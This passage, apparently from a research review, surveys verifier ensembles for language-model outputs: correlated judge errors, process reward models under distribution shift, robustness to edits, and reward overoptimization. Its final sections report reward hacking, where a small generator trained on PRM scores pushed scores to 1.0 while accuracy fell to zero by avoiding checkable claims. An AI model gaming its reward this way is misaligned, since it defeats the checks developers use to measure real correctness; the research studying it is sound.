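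These differences may explain part of the contrast, but the size of Weaver's gain remains unexplained. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that combining up to 15 verifiers raised accuracy by as much as 8.5 per cent over the most accurate one, whereas Kohli's panel never clearly beat its best judge. The Weaver team also found that each additional verifier helped less and attribute this to shared biases on hard examples, but they do not report error correlations. To explain the contrast, researchers would need to measure how often Weaver's verifiers prefer the same wrong solution over a correct one.

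### When one vote decides

A new verifier can make a panel more accurate without changing its effective number. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, Shu (2026) had seven LLM judges assess 3,241 solutions to 463 programming problems, then replaced one judge's vote with the result of running about a fifth of the problem's tests. The panel's accuracy rose from 82.4 to 84.3 per cent, while its effective number went from 2.61 to 2.57, a difference well within the margin of error.

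All of the gain came from the 16.2 per cent of solutions on which the judges had split four to three. Accuracy on these rose by 11.2 points, and on the rest it did not change at all. The proof is short:

- With an odd number $k$ of judges, the panel accepts a solution if at least $(k+1)/2$ of them do, and replacing one vote changes that count by at most 1.
- The verdict can therefore change only if the count was $(k-1)/2$ or $(k+1)/2$, which means that one vote decided it.

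The effective number did not reflect the improvement for two reasons. Replacing one of seven judges changes only 6 of the 21 pairwise correlations, and the tests' errors were about as correlated with the judges' errors (0.31) as the judges' errors were with each other (0.28). But the tests were much more accurate, at 87.6 per cent against the judges' average of 74 per cent. A developer who kept only verifiers that raised the effective number would have rejected the tests even though they were useful.

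The size of the gain depends on whose vote the tests replace. On the four-to-three votes, the panel was right 62.1 per cent of the time and the tests 81.7 per cent. The tests can overturn a decision only if they replace one of the four judges in the majority. Shu picked the judge at random, so the panel gained four sevenths of the 19.6-point difference, or 11.2 points. If the tests always replaced a judge in the majority, they would decide every four-to-three vote and the panel would gain the full 19.6 points.

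| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Accept every solution | 80.4% |
| Majority vote of seven judges | 82.4% |
| Tests replace a random judge | 84.3% |
| Tests decide every four-to-three vote | 85.6% |
| Best single judge | 87.2% |
| Tests alone | 87.6% |

The tests alone did better than any combination that Shu tried, partly because they were a subset of the tests that defined a correct solution. Any solution that failed one had to be wrong, but the combined rule still accepted such a solution if at least five judges approved it. A rule that rejected every failed solution and used the judges only on the rest might have done better than the tests alone, but Shu did not test it. The panel of judges was also weak. It did only two points better than accepting every solution, and one judge was right just 58.5 per cent of the time.

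Shared errors still reduced the benefit of adding the tests. Shu simulated signals with the same overall accuracy as the tests but with randomly placed errors. These raised accuracy on the four-to-three votes by an average of 14.6 points, compared with 11.2 for the real tests. The real tests did worse because they were more likely to be wrong on the solutions that divided the judges.

This result suggests that a PRM too slow to run on every solution could be run only when the other verifiers are nearly tied. Used this way, it could not have corrected most of the panel's errors in Shu's study, because 370 of the 569 were on solutions where the margin was three votes or more, too large for one replaced vote to reverse.

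### One verifier's errors within a training group

A single verifier's errors can also be correlated across solutions to the same problem. This matters in GRPO training, where an answer check scores a group of solutions, because several methods for correcting reward errors assume that the errors are independent.

Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, studied 24,998 groups of eight solutions by a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Rule-based checks compared each final answer with the known one. Xin estimated that the checks' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within groups, which makes eight checks equivalent to 1.7 independent ones. The correlation was near zero for answers with units and 0.09 for answers with stray spaces, but 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots. This pattern is plausible because solutions to one problem often express the answer in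 the same form, and a check that cannot read that form will reject them all.

The overall figure is less certain than its narrow confidence interval (0.50 to 0.56) suggests. Xin did not separate these errors from problem difficulty, which can also make all eight solutions succeed or fail together. Xin also computed the estimate from the checks' verdicts without using the study's 5,556 human labels, so the figure may partly measure how often the generator's answers were wrong together.

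If a check wrongly rejects every solution in a group, the rewards are equal and the group provides no training signal, but no wrong solution is rewarded. About 65 per cent of the groups had equal rewards, whereas about 10 per cent would be expected if every problem were equally difficult. Differences in difficulty could account for much of this gap.

Xin argues that adding verifiers does not address the problem, because the correlation is between solutions, not between verifiers. That is true of verifiers that misparse the same answers, but a verifier that can parse them would correct all of those errors at once. In the human-labelled sample, exact matching was right on 72.0 per cent of fractions, while comparing numerical values was right on 98.7 per cent.

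## Performance on new tasks and new model families

Most of the gains described so far come from tests on the same kinds of problem used to fit the verifiers or their weights, often with the same generator. Developers usually want to use a verifier on something different, such as another subject, a newer generator or longer solutions. This difference is called a distribution shift.

### Four shifts and how to test them

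| Shift | Example | Hold-out design |
|---|---|---|
| New problems | other questions from the same exam | split by problem, with all solutions to a problem on the same side |
| New domain | from maths to law | leave out a whole subject or benchmark |
| New generator | from Llama to DeepSeek | leave out a model family, and keep the problems the same |
| New style or length | from five steps to fifty | fit on short solutions and test on long ones by the same generator |

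In a test on new problems, an ensemble keeps the weights it learned on the fitting set. For the other three shifts, the experimenter can either freeze the weights (carry them over unchanged) or refit them on labelled solutions from the new setting. Only freezing them tests whether the ensemble itself generalises. Results after refitting show how well the method works for a developer who labels new data each time.

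A process reward model (PRM) can fail on a new task because the old threshold no longer suits its scores, or because its scores no longer distinguish sound solutions from faulty ones. Suppose a PRM scores sound solutions at about 0.9 and faulty ones at about 0.5 in maths, but at 0.6 and 0.2 in law. A threshold of 0.7 carried over from maths rejects every legal solution, although the PRM separates good from bad as well as before. Refitting the threshold fixes this. If sound and faulty legal solutions both scored 0.6, no threshold could separate them. *When Are Finite-Sample Certificates Non-Vacuous for Verifier-Guided RLVR?* (2026) describes a design that distinguishes the two cases. It compares a threshold carried over from another task with one fitted on 200 problems from the new task, and tests both on the same 800 further problems.

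Several distribution shifts often occur at once. For example, a reasoning model such as DeepSeek-R1 writes much longer solutions than Llama 3.1 8B, so moving a verifier from one to the other changes both the generator and the solution length. An experimenter can separate the two effects by comparing short and long solutions within each generator.

### From mathematics to other subjects

PRMs trained on maths add little to a majority vote in subjects far from maths. *VersaPRM* compared plain votes with PRM-weighted votes, using solutions that Llama 3.1 8B wrote for about 2,060 questions from the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro. The table shows the percentage accuracy of a plain vote over 16 solutions and the percentage points that each PRM's weights added.

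| Subject | Plain vote | Math-Shepherd | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 62.4 | +1.7 | +4.8 |
| Physics | 58.5 | +3.3 | +2.9 |
| Chemistry | 58.7 | +1.5 | +2.0 |
| Law | 35.9 | +1.3 | +0.4 |
| Psychology | 61.6 | −0.1 | +0.7 |
| Biology | 75.4 | 0.0 | +0.3 |
| Philosophy | 44.8 | −0.1 | +0.3 |
| History | 49.2 | +0.7 | +0.2 |
| All except maths | 56.6 | +0.4 | +0.7 |

No subject has more than 150 questions, so the figures for single subjects are rough. Across all subjects except maths, the Qwen PRM gained about 14 correct answers out of 1,900 questions.

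The team then fine-tuned a maths PRM on solutions to other MMLU-Pro questions, the same data that Lee and colleagues used. The resulting model, VersaPRM, outperformed the maths PRMs in every subject. In a separate comparison on law, it improved accuracy over majority voting by 7.9 percentage points (about 11 questions in 145), while the Qwen PRM improved it by 1.3.

This result is weaker evidence of generalisation than it seems. VersaPRM's training data covered all 14 subjects, and the same generator wrote the training and test solutions, so only the questions were new. The team also trained one PRM on the maths part of the data and another on a random sample of the same size from all subjects. The second did better in maths and in the other subjects, so VersaPRM's advantage did not come only from learning the format of MMLU-Pro questions. But the random sample included all the subjects tested,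 so the experiment shows that training on a subject helps, but not how well the PRM would do on subjects missing from its training data.

Covering a new subject also requires usable labels. The team checked the automatic step labels by hand and agreed with them for 83 per cent of the solutions labelled sound and 70 per cent of those labelled faulty. The labelling model had been given the right answer and detailed definitions of a good step. Without these, agreement on the solutions labelled sound fell to 7 per cent. The method therefore suits subjects with known answers better than open-ended work.

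One small test used solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model than the 8-billion-parameter Llama model that generated VersaPRM's training solutions. With 16 solutions to each law question, weighting votes by VersaPRM's scores did slightly better than an unweighted vote, and better than weighting by the maths PRMs. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one subject and about 145 questions.

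### Judging the link between steps

*ContextPRM* (2025) starts from the same maths PRM and the same training solutions, but it reads only the problem, the previous step and the current step, whereas an ordinary PRM reads the problem and every step so far. ContextPRM learns to judge whether the current step follows properly. GPT-4o-mini relabelled the data by this standard and placed the first error earlier than the original labels did in 43 per cent of solutions.

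In the nine subjects furthest from maths, weighting votes with ContextPRM beat the plain vote by 6.5 points on average, compared with 2.2 for VersaPRM. In maths, ContextPRM did 2.2 per cent worse than VersaPRM. The large gain outside maths required both ContextPRM's new labels and its new input format. The labels alone improved on VersaPRM by 0.8 points there and the format alone by 1.1, but together they improved on it by 4.3.

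Another experiment did test unseen subjects, by training a separate model on each subject and testing it on all of them. The average gain over the vote was 3.6 points after training on psychology, 3.4 on philosophy and 2.9 on health, compared with 2.7 for VersaPRM, which had trained on all 14 subjects. Training on physics gave 1.7 points and training on history 1.2. Each model had already learned from human step labels in maths, so these gains came from maths plus one other subject. The generator and the multiple-choice format stayed the same.

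The ContextPRM paper attributes the transfer to a logical flow that all subjects share, but its examples only partly support this. In one question, about which vitamin the body needs to break down fatty acids by beta-oxidation, the right answer is riboflavin but the solution gives biotin. VersaPRM scored this step 0.98 and ContextPRM scored it 0.01. The error is factual, so nobody could catch it by logic alone. ContextPRM's labels also count factual errors as bad steps, so the training may have improved the model's use of biochemical knowledge already in its base model.

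### Supervised and reinforcement learning on tool use

Maths PRMs fail more completely when the steps are an agent's actions. On ToolPRMBench, where a verifier has to pick the better of two actions, three maths PRMs had average accuracies between 50.8 and 52.8 per cent, which is close to chance.

ToolPRMBench (Li et al.) also compares three ways of training a verifier for tool use. All three start from Qwen3-4B and use training items based on two agent benchmarks, BFCL and ToolSandbox. The first verifier learned to output only a verdict, and the second learned to imitate a larger model's reasoning before the verdict. The third was trained with reinforcement learning, writing its own reasoning and getting a reward when it picked the right action. The table gives average accuracy on new items from the two training benchmarks and on two benchmarks left out of training, GTA and ToolTalk.

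| Verifier | BFCL and ToolSandbox | GTA and ToolTalk |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 34.0 | 64.9 |
| Supervised, verdict only | 62.7 | 51.6 |
| Supervised, with reasoning | 70.4 | 56.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.2 | 79.0 |

Both supervised verifiers improved greatly on the familiar benchmarks but fell by 13 and 9 points on the unseen ones. The verifier trained by reinforcement learning improved on both, gaining 14 points on the unseen ones. Writing out its reasoning cannot explain the difference, because one of the supervised verifiers also wrote out its reasoning. Li and colleagues suggest that supervised training encourages a model to rely on patterns specific to its training data.

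The comparison uses one small base model and two unseen benchmarks. Much of the difference between the verifiers comes from GTA, where the verdict-only verifier scored 38.1 per cent and the one trained with reinforcement learning scored 84.7 per cent. A larger model would also have helped, since Qwen3-14B averaged 77.4 per cent on the two unseen benchmarks without any training as a verifier.

*Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) found a related pattern in value models, which estimate the chance that a partial solution will succeed. On data like the training set, a model that wrote out its reasoning was modestly more accurate than one that output only a number. The advantage grew on less familiar problems, and on AIME 2024 the reasoning model's squared error was less than half the other's. A verifier that writes before it scores also did better in Lee and colleagues' comparison, so writing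 first may help with new tasks.

### The same verifier with different generators

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studied how a verifier's usefulness depends on whose solutions it checks. The study tested 37 open models from seven families on nine benchmarks, ranging from Sudoku and maths to factual questions. The verifiers were LLM judges that accepted or rejected each solution.

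Their measure, verifier gain, is based on rejection sampling, in which a generator keeps writing solutions until the verifier accepts one. Let $a$ be the generator's accuracy, $t$ the share of right solutions that the verifier accepts and $f$ the share of wrong solutions that it accepts. The verifier's precision is the share of accepted solutions that are right, and the gain is the precision minus the generator's accuracy:

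$$\text{gain} = \frac{a\,t}{a\,t + (1-a)\,f} - a$$

Suppose the generator is right 60 per cent of the time. Verifier X accepts 90 per cent of right solutions and 60 per cent of wrong ones, so its precision is 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.24), or 69.2 per cent, a gain of 9.2 points over the generator. Verifier Y accepts 50 per cent of right solutions and 10 per cent of wrong ones, so its precision is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.04), or 88.2 per cent, a gain of 28.2 points. X is more accurate overall, with 70 per cent of its verdicts correct against 66 per cent for Y, but Y gives a much larger gain. But the generator has to write an average of 2.9 solutions before Y accepts one, compared with 1.3 for X.

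The formula, like a pooled AUC, can credit a verifier for only recognising easy problems. Suppose half the problems are easy, with 90 per cent of solutions right, and half are hard, with 10 per cent right. A verifier accepts 90 per cent of solutions to easy problems and 10 per cent of solutions to hard ones, whether or not they are right. Its precision is 82 per cent and the generator's accuracy is 50 per cent, so the formula gives a gain of 32 percentage points. But rejection sampling with this verifier would not improve accuracy, because the accepted solutions to each problem are right no more often than the rejected ones.

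Lu and colleagues compared the formula with real rejection sampling for 144 pairs of models. Verifier gain predicted which pairs improved most, and the correlation was stronger with up to ten attempts per problem than with three. The measure is therefore useful for ranking pairs, but it may overstate the real improvement.

### Why similar models make poor checkers

Gains were largest when the generator and verifier came from different families, smaller when they were different models from the same family, and smallest when a model checked its own solutions. Stronger problem solvers were no better than weaker ones at improving their own answers. They were more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves and other models in their family, and slightly less likely to accept wrong solutions from other families.

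The team then measured how similar two models' solutions were, using the cosine similarity between numerical representations of them. The verifier accepted wrong solutions more often when the two models' solutions were more similar. Across families, verifier gain also fell as similarity rose, but within families the gains were too small to show a clear trend. The increase in wrong acceptances fits Kuai and colleagues' finding that a judge's approvals were more often wrong for models whose failures resembled its own.

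Reasoning models may gain little from checking their own solutions because they already check while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" or "wait" appeared in 96 per cent of solutions by Qwen3 models and 73 per cent of those by DeepSeek models, compared with 1 to 2 per cent for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Consistent with this, post-training made the Qwen models better at solving problems and at checking other families' solutions, but reduced what they gained from checking their own.

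Part of the order may come from the generators' accuracy. If verifier X checks a generator that is right 90 per cent of the time, and accepts the same shares of right and wrong solutions as before, its gain falls from 9.2 to 3.1 points. For a strong Qwen3 verifier, the other models in its family are mostly strong too and leave little room for improvement, while the other families include much weaker models. Verifiers also accept more wrong solutions from similar models, which is better evidence of a shared bias because it does not depend directly on the generator's accuracy. But strong models' mistakes may be harder for any verifier to spot, which could also explain the higher acceptance.

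The family labels are also imperfect. The study's DeepSeek models are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further on DeepSeek-R1's output, yet a Qwen2.5 model checking one of them counted as a cross-family pair. Experimenters who leave out a family should check for shared base models as well as shared names.

Gains also depended on the type of task, and were higher for Sudoku, logic puzzles and maths than for questions that test factual knowledge. Checking a Sudoku solution is much easier than finding one, whereas checking a fact requires knowing it. This may be one reason the verifiers in Liu's panel study did so poorly on GPQA.

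Lu and colleagues did not fit any verifier on one set of generators and test it on another, and none of their verifiers was a PRM. Their results help with choosing a verifier for a given generator, but a trained verifier could respond differently to a generator missing from its training data.

### A verifier that transfers to new models but not new benchmarks

Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026), in *Divergent Paths*, tested both kinds of transfer with one trained verifier. Their model, Precog-RM, predicts whether an agent's run will succeed. It converts each action and each response from the environment into a vector, and a small network combines these into one vector $z$ for the run. To judge a new run, it needs a few labelled runs of the same task, usually four successes and four failures. It averages the vectors of each group to get two reference points, $c_{\text{pass}}$ and $c_{\text{fail}}$,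 and compares the distances:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{e^{-\lVert z-c_{\text{pass}}\rVert}}{e^{-\lVert z-c_{\text{pass}}\rVert}+e^{-\lVert z-c_{\text{fail}}\rVert}}$$

Precog-RM predicts a run's chance of success from its distances to labelled successes and failures. A run at distance 1 from the successes and 2 from the failures, for example, has a predicted chance of 73 per cent. Precog-RM is an outcome verifier with some labels for every new task, so its transfer problem is easier than that of a PRM with none. All the tests used tasks absent from training, and the AUC was computed within each task.

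The agents were DeepSeek-V3.2, a Qwen3 model and GPT-5-mini. When Precog-RM trained on runs by one agent, its average AUC on the other two was 0.795. When it trained on two, its AUC on the third was 0.835, and when it trained on all three, its AUC was about 0.86. Adding a second agent therefore closed more than half of the gap between training on one agent and training on all three, and it improved the AUC whichever agent was unseen.

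Part of this gain may come from additional training tasks, although Gill and colleagues attribute all of it to the variety of models because every model attempted the same tasks. They trained only on tasks where a model had at least eight successes and eight failures. On the BFCL benchmark, 36 tasks met this condition for GPT-5-mini and 93 for DeepSeek-V3.2, so adding a second model could also add tasks that the first had almost always passed or failed.

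The results on unseen benchmarks were much worse. Besides BFCL, the team used Tau2-Bench, which tests customer service, and AgentClinic, which tests medical diagnosis. The table gives the AUC for each benchmark.

| Benchmarks used in training | Tau2-Bench | BFCL | AgentClinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the one tested | 0.923 | 0.879 | 0.793 |
| All three | 0.908 | 0.870 | 0.789 |
| The two others | 0.816 | 0.763 | 0.623 |
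| None (random network weights) | 0.829 | 0.807 | 0.678 |

Even with random weights, the network scored well above chance, because it could still compare new runs with the labelled ones. Training it on two of the benchmarks and testing it on the third gave worse results than random weights in all three cases, apparently because training discarded distinctions that mattered on the new benchmark. Training on all three benchmarks worked almost as well as training on the target benchmark alone, so the practical remedy, as with VersaPRM, is to include the target domain in the training data.

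### Ensembles with frozen weights

An ensemble with weights fitted on one task can do worse on a new task than an equal vote, even if its members' judgements are still informative. Suppose a PRM judges maths solutions correctly about 90 per cent of the time and an LLM judge about 65 per cent, with independent errors. Naive Bayes weights fitted on maths favour the PRM whenever the two disagree. In law, the PRM is right only 55 per cent of the time and the judge 80 per cent. With the maths weights, the ensemble still follows the PRM and is right 55 per cent of the time. With refitted weights it follows the judge and reaches 80 per cent, while an equal vote with ties broken at random reaches 67.5 per cent.

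Few studies have tested verifier ensembles on new tasks or model families. Saad-Falcon and colleagues refitted Weaver's weights on each benchmark, and Lifshitz and colleagues chose a new set of checks for each field. Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, came closer. They trained a small network to weight six LLM judges differently for each item, fixed the design after ten tests, and then applied it to six more. Compared with equal weighting, the network improved rank correlation with human ratings by an average of 0.079 in the first ten tests and 0.060 across all sixteen, which implies a smaller gain of about 0.03 in the six new ones. However, the fixed design was a training procedure, and the paper does not describe applying weights trained on one dataset to another.

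Three studies did carry a fitted combination or a fixed set of checks to new data:

- *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) combined several measures of uncertainty about the answers of models that handle text, images and sound. Moving the weights to another part of the data changed the AUC by an average of −0.015 for one generator and −0.001 for the other. Moving them between generators changed the pooled AUC by at most 0.006. The worst single cases lost 0.04 to 0.06, where the weights relied on a measure that worked poorly in the new setting.
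- *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (2026) fitted a combination of predictors on two collections of counselling sessions and tested it on a third. Its rank correlation with expert ratings was 0.533, higher than the 0.420 from fitting within the third collection. With only 110 to 142 sessions for fitting, larger collections could change the order.
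- *AutoPyVerifier* (2026) learned sets of small checking programs from GPT-4.1's outputs and applied them unchanged to other generators. They often transferred well, improving F1 by up to 54.4 points, but some sets brought no gain or a slight loss, for example with GPT-5.4 on a function-calling benchmark.

In the first study, the fitted combination did worse than the best single measure on some parts of the data even before transfer. A small drop in performance after transfer may therefore mean only that the fitted weights added little to begin with.

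A frozen ensemble is worth running only if it beats the simpler approach of choosing one verifier on existing tasks and using it on new ones. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) tested this simpler approach by picking the most accurate of 30 judges on five benchmarks and evaluating it on a sixth, leaving out each benchmark in turn. The chosen judge ranked between first and ninth on the new benchmark, and was on average 2.2 points less accurate than the best judge there.

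None of these studies combined a PRM with other verifiers, and none varied tasks and generator families together over shared pools of candidate solutions. It is therefore unknown whether ensemble weights that include a PRM would transfer.

### The missing experiment

A grid of tasks and generator families would show whether verifier ensembles generalise. With five tasks, such as maths, science, law, programming and tool use, and five unrelated families, the grid would have 25 cells. Each family would write 16 solutions to every problem, and every verifier would score the same solutions. For each test cell, the experimenter would fit the ensemble's weights three times: without that task (20 cells remain), without that family (20 remain), and without either (16 remain). The first two fits would show whether a new task or a new family lowers performance, and the third is closest to a new application,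 where both may be new.

Four selectors would then choose from the same solutions in the cell left out:

- the ensemble with frozen weights;
- the ensemble with weights refitted on 100 labelled problems from the new cell;
- a plain average of the normalised scores;
- the single verifier that did best in the fitting cells.

Comparing the frozen ensemble with the plain average would show whether carrying over the learned weights helps, and comparing the refitted ensemble with the frozen one would show how much the new labels help. Repeating both comparisons without the PRM would show whether it still adds information after the shift. All of these comparisons should include majority-vote shares among the scores.

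The problems used for refitting must be separate from those used for testing. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), which studied the recalibration of LLM judges across domains, keeps four sets apart: one to fit on the old domain, one to measure accuracy there, a small labelled sample from the new domain, and an untouched test set. The labelled sample has 16 items. At an accuracy of 70 per cent, its standard error would be 11 points, so a grid for comparing ensembles would need far more items. The experimenter should also record what each verifier was trained on, because a maths PRM was trained on maths even if the ensemble's weights were fitted on other domains.

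If each task has 1,000 test problems and two selectors differ in correctness on 10 per cent of them, the standard error of their average difference across the grid would be between 0.2 and 0.45 points, depending on how similar the results are across model families. A one-point gain from the PRM would be clear, but a half-point gain, like the one the medical PRM added to voting, might not be. The grid would contain 440,000 solutions, including those to the problems used for refitting, which is fewer than half the number the medical PRM scored.

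## Robustness to rewriting and to optimisation

A verifier can score a solution differently after someone rephrases or reorders it, even though its correctness has not changed. It can also fail under optimisation, when best-of-N selection or a training algorithm favours high scores and therefore favours solutions that the verifier overrates.

### Edits that leave correctness unchanged

*EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) tested five public PRMs and an LLM judge on edited solutions. Llama 3 70B wrote five solutions to each of 1,000 maths problems, and the team prompted it to insert a mistake into half of them. The team discarded unusable items and edited the remaining 4,687 solutions in three ways: adding steps that only restate earlier ones, swapping steps that don't depend on each other, and adding phrases that express confidence. The table shows the correlation between each verifier's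 score and the correctness of the final answer, before and after each edit.

| Verifier | Unedited | Restated steps | Reordered steps | Confident phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 0.381 | 0.253 | 0.229 | 0.370 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.434 | 0.345 | 0.399 | 0.419 |
| Skywork PRM | 0.412 | 0.364 | 0.297 | 0.392 |
| DeepSeek PRM | 0.395 | 0.302 | 0.346 | 0.385 |
| RLHFlow PRM | 0.100 | 0.159 | 0.114 | 0.098 |
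| Llama 3 8B as judge | 0.340 | 0.330 | 0.326 | 0.334 |

Restated steps were the most harmful edit for the Qwen and DeepSeek PRMs, while reordering was the most harmful for Math-Shepherd and Skywork. The RLHFlow PRM's correlation was already low on unedited solutions. The edits hardly affected the judge, which was less informative than Math-Shepherd on unedited solutions but clearly more informative after reordering. An ensemble with weights fitted on unedited solutions would therefore give too much weight to Math-Shepherd, and too little to the judge, on reordered ones.

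Some of the effect of reordering may be legitimate, because reordering can make a solution invalid. Experts checked 500 edited solutions and judged 11.3 per cent of the reordered ones invalid, usually because a step used something that a later step defined. The solutions they did not check may contain similar faults.

The effect of restated steps depends on how step scores are combined. Shihab and colleagues used the mean for every PRM. If a solution has $k$ steps with an average score of $\bar r$, adding $m$ steps with an average score of $\bar r_{\text{new}}$ changes the mean by

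$$\frac{m}{k+m}\left(\bar r_{\text{new}} - \bar r\right)$$

For example, steps scored 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 have a mean of 0.70, and adding two restatements scored 0.9 raises it to 0.78. The minimum stays at 0.3 as long as the original steps keep their scores. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar et al., 2026) used the minimum for the same Qwen PRM and the last step's score for a Skywork PRM. Making solutions wordier lowered the scores by an average of only 0.01 for Qwen and 0.03 for Skywork. The edits mostly lengthened existing steps, so the two studies are not directly comparable. Still, a developer can probably avoid much of this weakness by not using the mean.

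### Whether different weaknesses cancel out

Averaging two PRMs' scores halves the effect of an edit that raises only one of them. This suggests combining PRMs with different weaknesses, but two PRMs whose main weaknesses differ can still overrate the same solutions. Restating steps raised the Qwen PRM's score by more than 10 per cent for 47.6 per cent of solutions, and Math-Shepherd's for 22.4 per cent. *EST-PRM* does not report how often both scores rose by this much. It would be 10.7 per cent of solutions if the rises were independent, but it could be anywhere from 0 to 22.4 per cent.

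The paper's only ensemble combines Math-Shepherd with the Llama judge. It takes the lower of their two scores for an edited solution and raises an alarm if that score is more than 10 per cent above Math-Shepherd's score for the original. The method caught 19 per cent of the solutions with restated steps and 34 per cent of the reordered ones, with false alarms on 5 to 6 per cent of unedited solutions. The lower score can pass the threshold only if Math-Shepherd's score does, so adding the judge can only remove alarms. The method also needs the original solution, which a developer would not usually have.

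Tiwari and colleagues suggest combining PRMs with complementary strengths but did not test this. Their evidence that the strengths are complementary is inconsistent. They write that Skywork reliably penalises a solution attached to the wrong problem while Qwen mostly fails to, yet the average score they report falls more for Qwen (0.32) than for Skywork (0.20). Neither study measured whether several PRMs together withstand edits better than the best one alone. Testing this would require scoring the same original and edited solutions with every PRM and comparing the resulting selections.

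### High scores for plausible wrong steps

PRMs also overrate many wrong steps that nobody has edited. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of wrong steps that verifiers accept on PRMBench. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM accepted 69 per cent, the generative PRM ThinkPRM-7B 49 per cent and GPT-4o 42 per cent. GenPRM-7B, also a generative PRM, accepted only 26 per cent but rejected almost half of the correct steps. PRMBench counts redundant steps as wrong, so these rates overstate how often the verifiers accept false statements.

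The team attributes the problem partly to unbalanced training data. In PRM800K, 73 per cent of step labels are positive but only 14 per cent of full solutions are correct, because most wrong solutions begin with several good steps. A PRM trained to label each step separately therefore becomes biased towards accepting steps. PRMs trained on the same data may share this bias, in which case combining them would not remove it.

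The team's remedy, PRISM, trains a PRM on pairs of possible next steps for the same partial solution. It uses a Bradley–Terry loss on steps instead of whole answers, so the PRM learns to score the good step above the bad one. PRM800K supplied about 26,000 pairs. To get more, the team used a later step from the same solution as the bad next step, since even a true statement does not follow if the work leading to it is missing. This gave about 220,000 pairs without new human labels. Training starts with easy pairs and moves on to harder ones.

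PRISM lowered the Qwen PRM's false-positive rate from 69.3 to 47.1 per cent, but it also raised the share of correct steps that the PRM rejected from about 4 to 13 per cent. The full reduction in the false-positive rate required both the new loss and the extra data. The loss alone lowered it to 61.1 per cent, and the extra data with the ordinary loss lowered it to 67.0.

Agrawal and colleagues argue that this trade is worthwhile because false positives limit best-of-N while false negatives only slow it down. If the system returns a random accepted solution, accuracy in a large pool approaches the verifier's precision. This limit is 100 per cent for a verifier that accepts some right solutions and no wrong ones, however many right ones it rejects. But every verifier in the comparison accepts some wrong steps, so false negatives also lower the limit. If the step rates above applied to whole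 solutions and the generator were right 30 per cent of the time, PRISM would raise the limit from 37 to 44 per cent. Without the extra false negatives, the limit would be 47 per cent.

The team also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter generator with each PRM as the reward. Training with PRISM gave higher accuracy than training with the original PRM on GSM8K (42.5 against 31.2 per cent) and MATH (15.8 against 14.2 per cent), but accuracy was about a point lower on olympiad problems. The comparison does not show whether training with either PRM improved the generator.

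### Why a larger pool can lower accuracy

Real PRM scores are continuous, so best-of-N depends on which solutions get the very highest scores. Suppose 60 per cent of a generator's solutions are right and a verifier scores them 0.9. Another 39 per cent are wrong and score 0.4. The last 1 per cent are wrong in a way that the verifier misses, and they score 0.99. This verifier ranks a right solution above a wrong one 97.5 per cent of the time. Best-of-N succeeds if the pool contains a right solution and none of the overrated ones, which has probability

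$$0.99^N - 0.39^N$$

The table shows the resulting accuracy in per cent. The other columns average the scores of two verifiers that each overrate 1 per cent of solutions. If only one of them overrates a wrong solution, the average is about 0.7, which is below the 0.9 of a correct solution, so the error is harmless.

| Pool size $N$ | One verifier | Two, half of their errors shared | Two, independent errors |
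|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| 4 | 93.7 | 95.6 | 97.3 |
| 16 | 85.1 | 92.3 | 99.6 |
| 64 | 52.6 | 72.6 | 98.4 |
| 256 | 7.6 | 27.7 | 93.8 |

Using one verifier to choose from 64 solutions gives worse results than taking the first solution. Adding a second verifier delays the decline, but by much less if the two share errors. Real verifiers can show the same effect on a smaller scale, as OpenAI's ORM did on the easiest MATH problems in *Let's Verify Step by Step*.

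Training puts more optimisation pressure on a PRM than selection does, because the generator can learn to write solutions that it would almost never have sampled before. Tiwari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter generator on AIME 2024 with PRM scores as the only reward. With a small Skywork PRM, the average score rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3 to 4 per cent. With the Qwen PRM, the score reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero, because the generator stopped making mathematical claims and so left no errors for the PRM to detect. The AIME problems are very hard for a generator of this size, so its accuracy might have stayed low with any reward, but the rise in scores still shows that the PRMs rewarded something other than correct answers.

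The team then used a model to reword solutions from the generator trained with the Skywork PRM. Rewording lowered their average score from 0.64 to 0.47. The average before training was 0.25, so 43 per cent of the gain came from wording. Rewording ordinary solutions had barely changed the scores given by a larger Skywork PRM. A verifier can therefore pass a test on ordinary solutions and still have weaknesses that training exposes.

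### Reward model ensembles in training

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first systematic measurements of this decline. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters, trained smaller reward models on its preferences, and optimised against the smaller ones. The gold score rose and then fell in both best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning.

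*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) repeated this design with ensembles of five reward models that had the same pretrained model and training data and differed only in their random seeds. In best-of-N with up to 12,500 samples, the gold score did not decline when the team used the lowest of the five scores or penalised disagreement. A plain average also prevented the decline with clean labels, but not when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, using the lowest score or penalising disagreement prevented the decline only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original generator. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as large, which significantly reduced performance.

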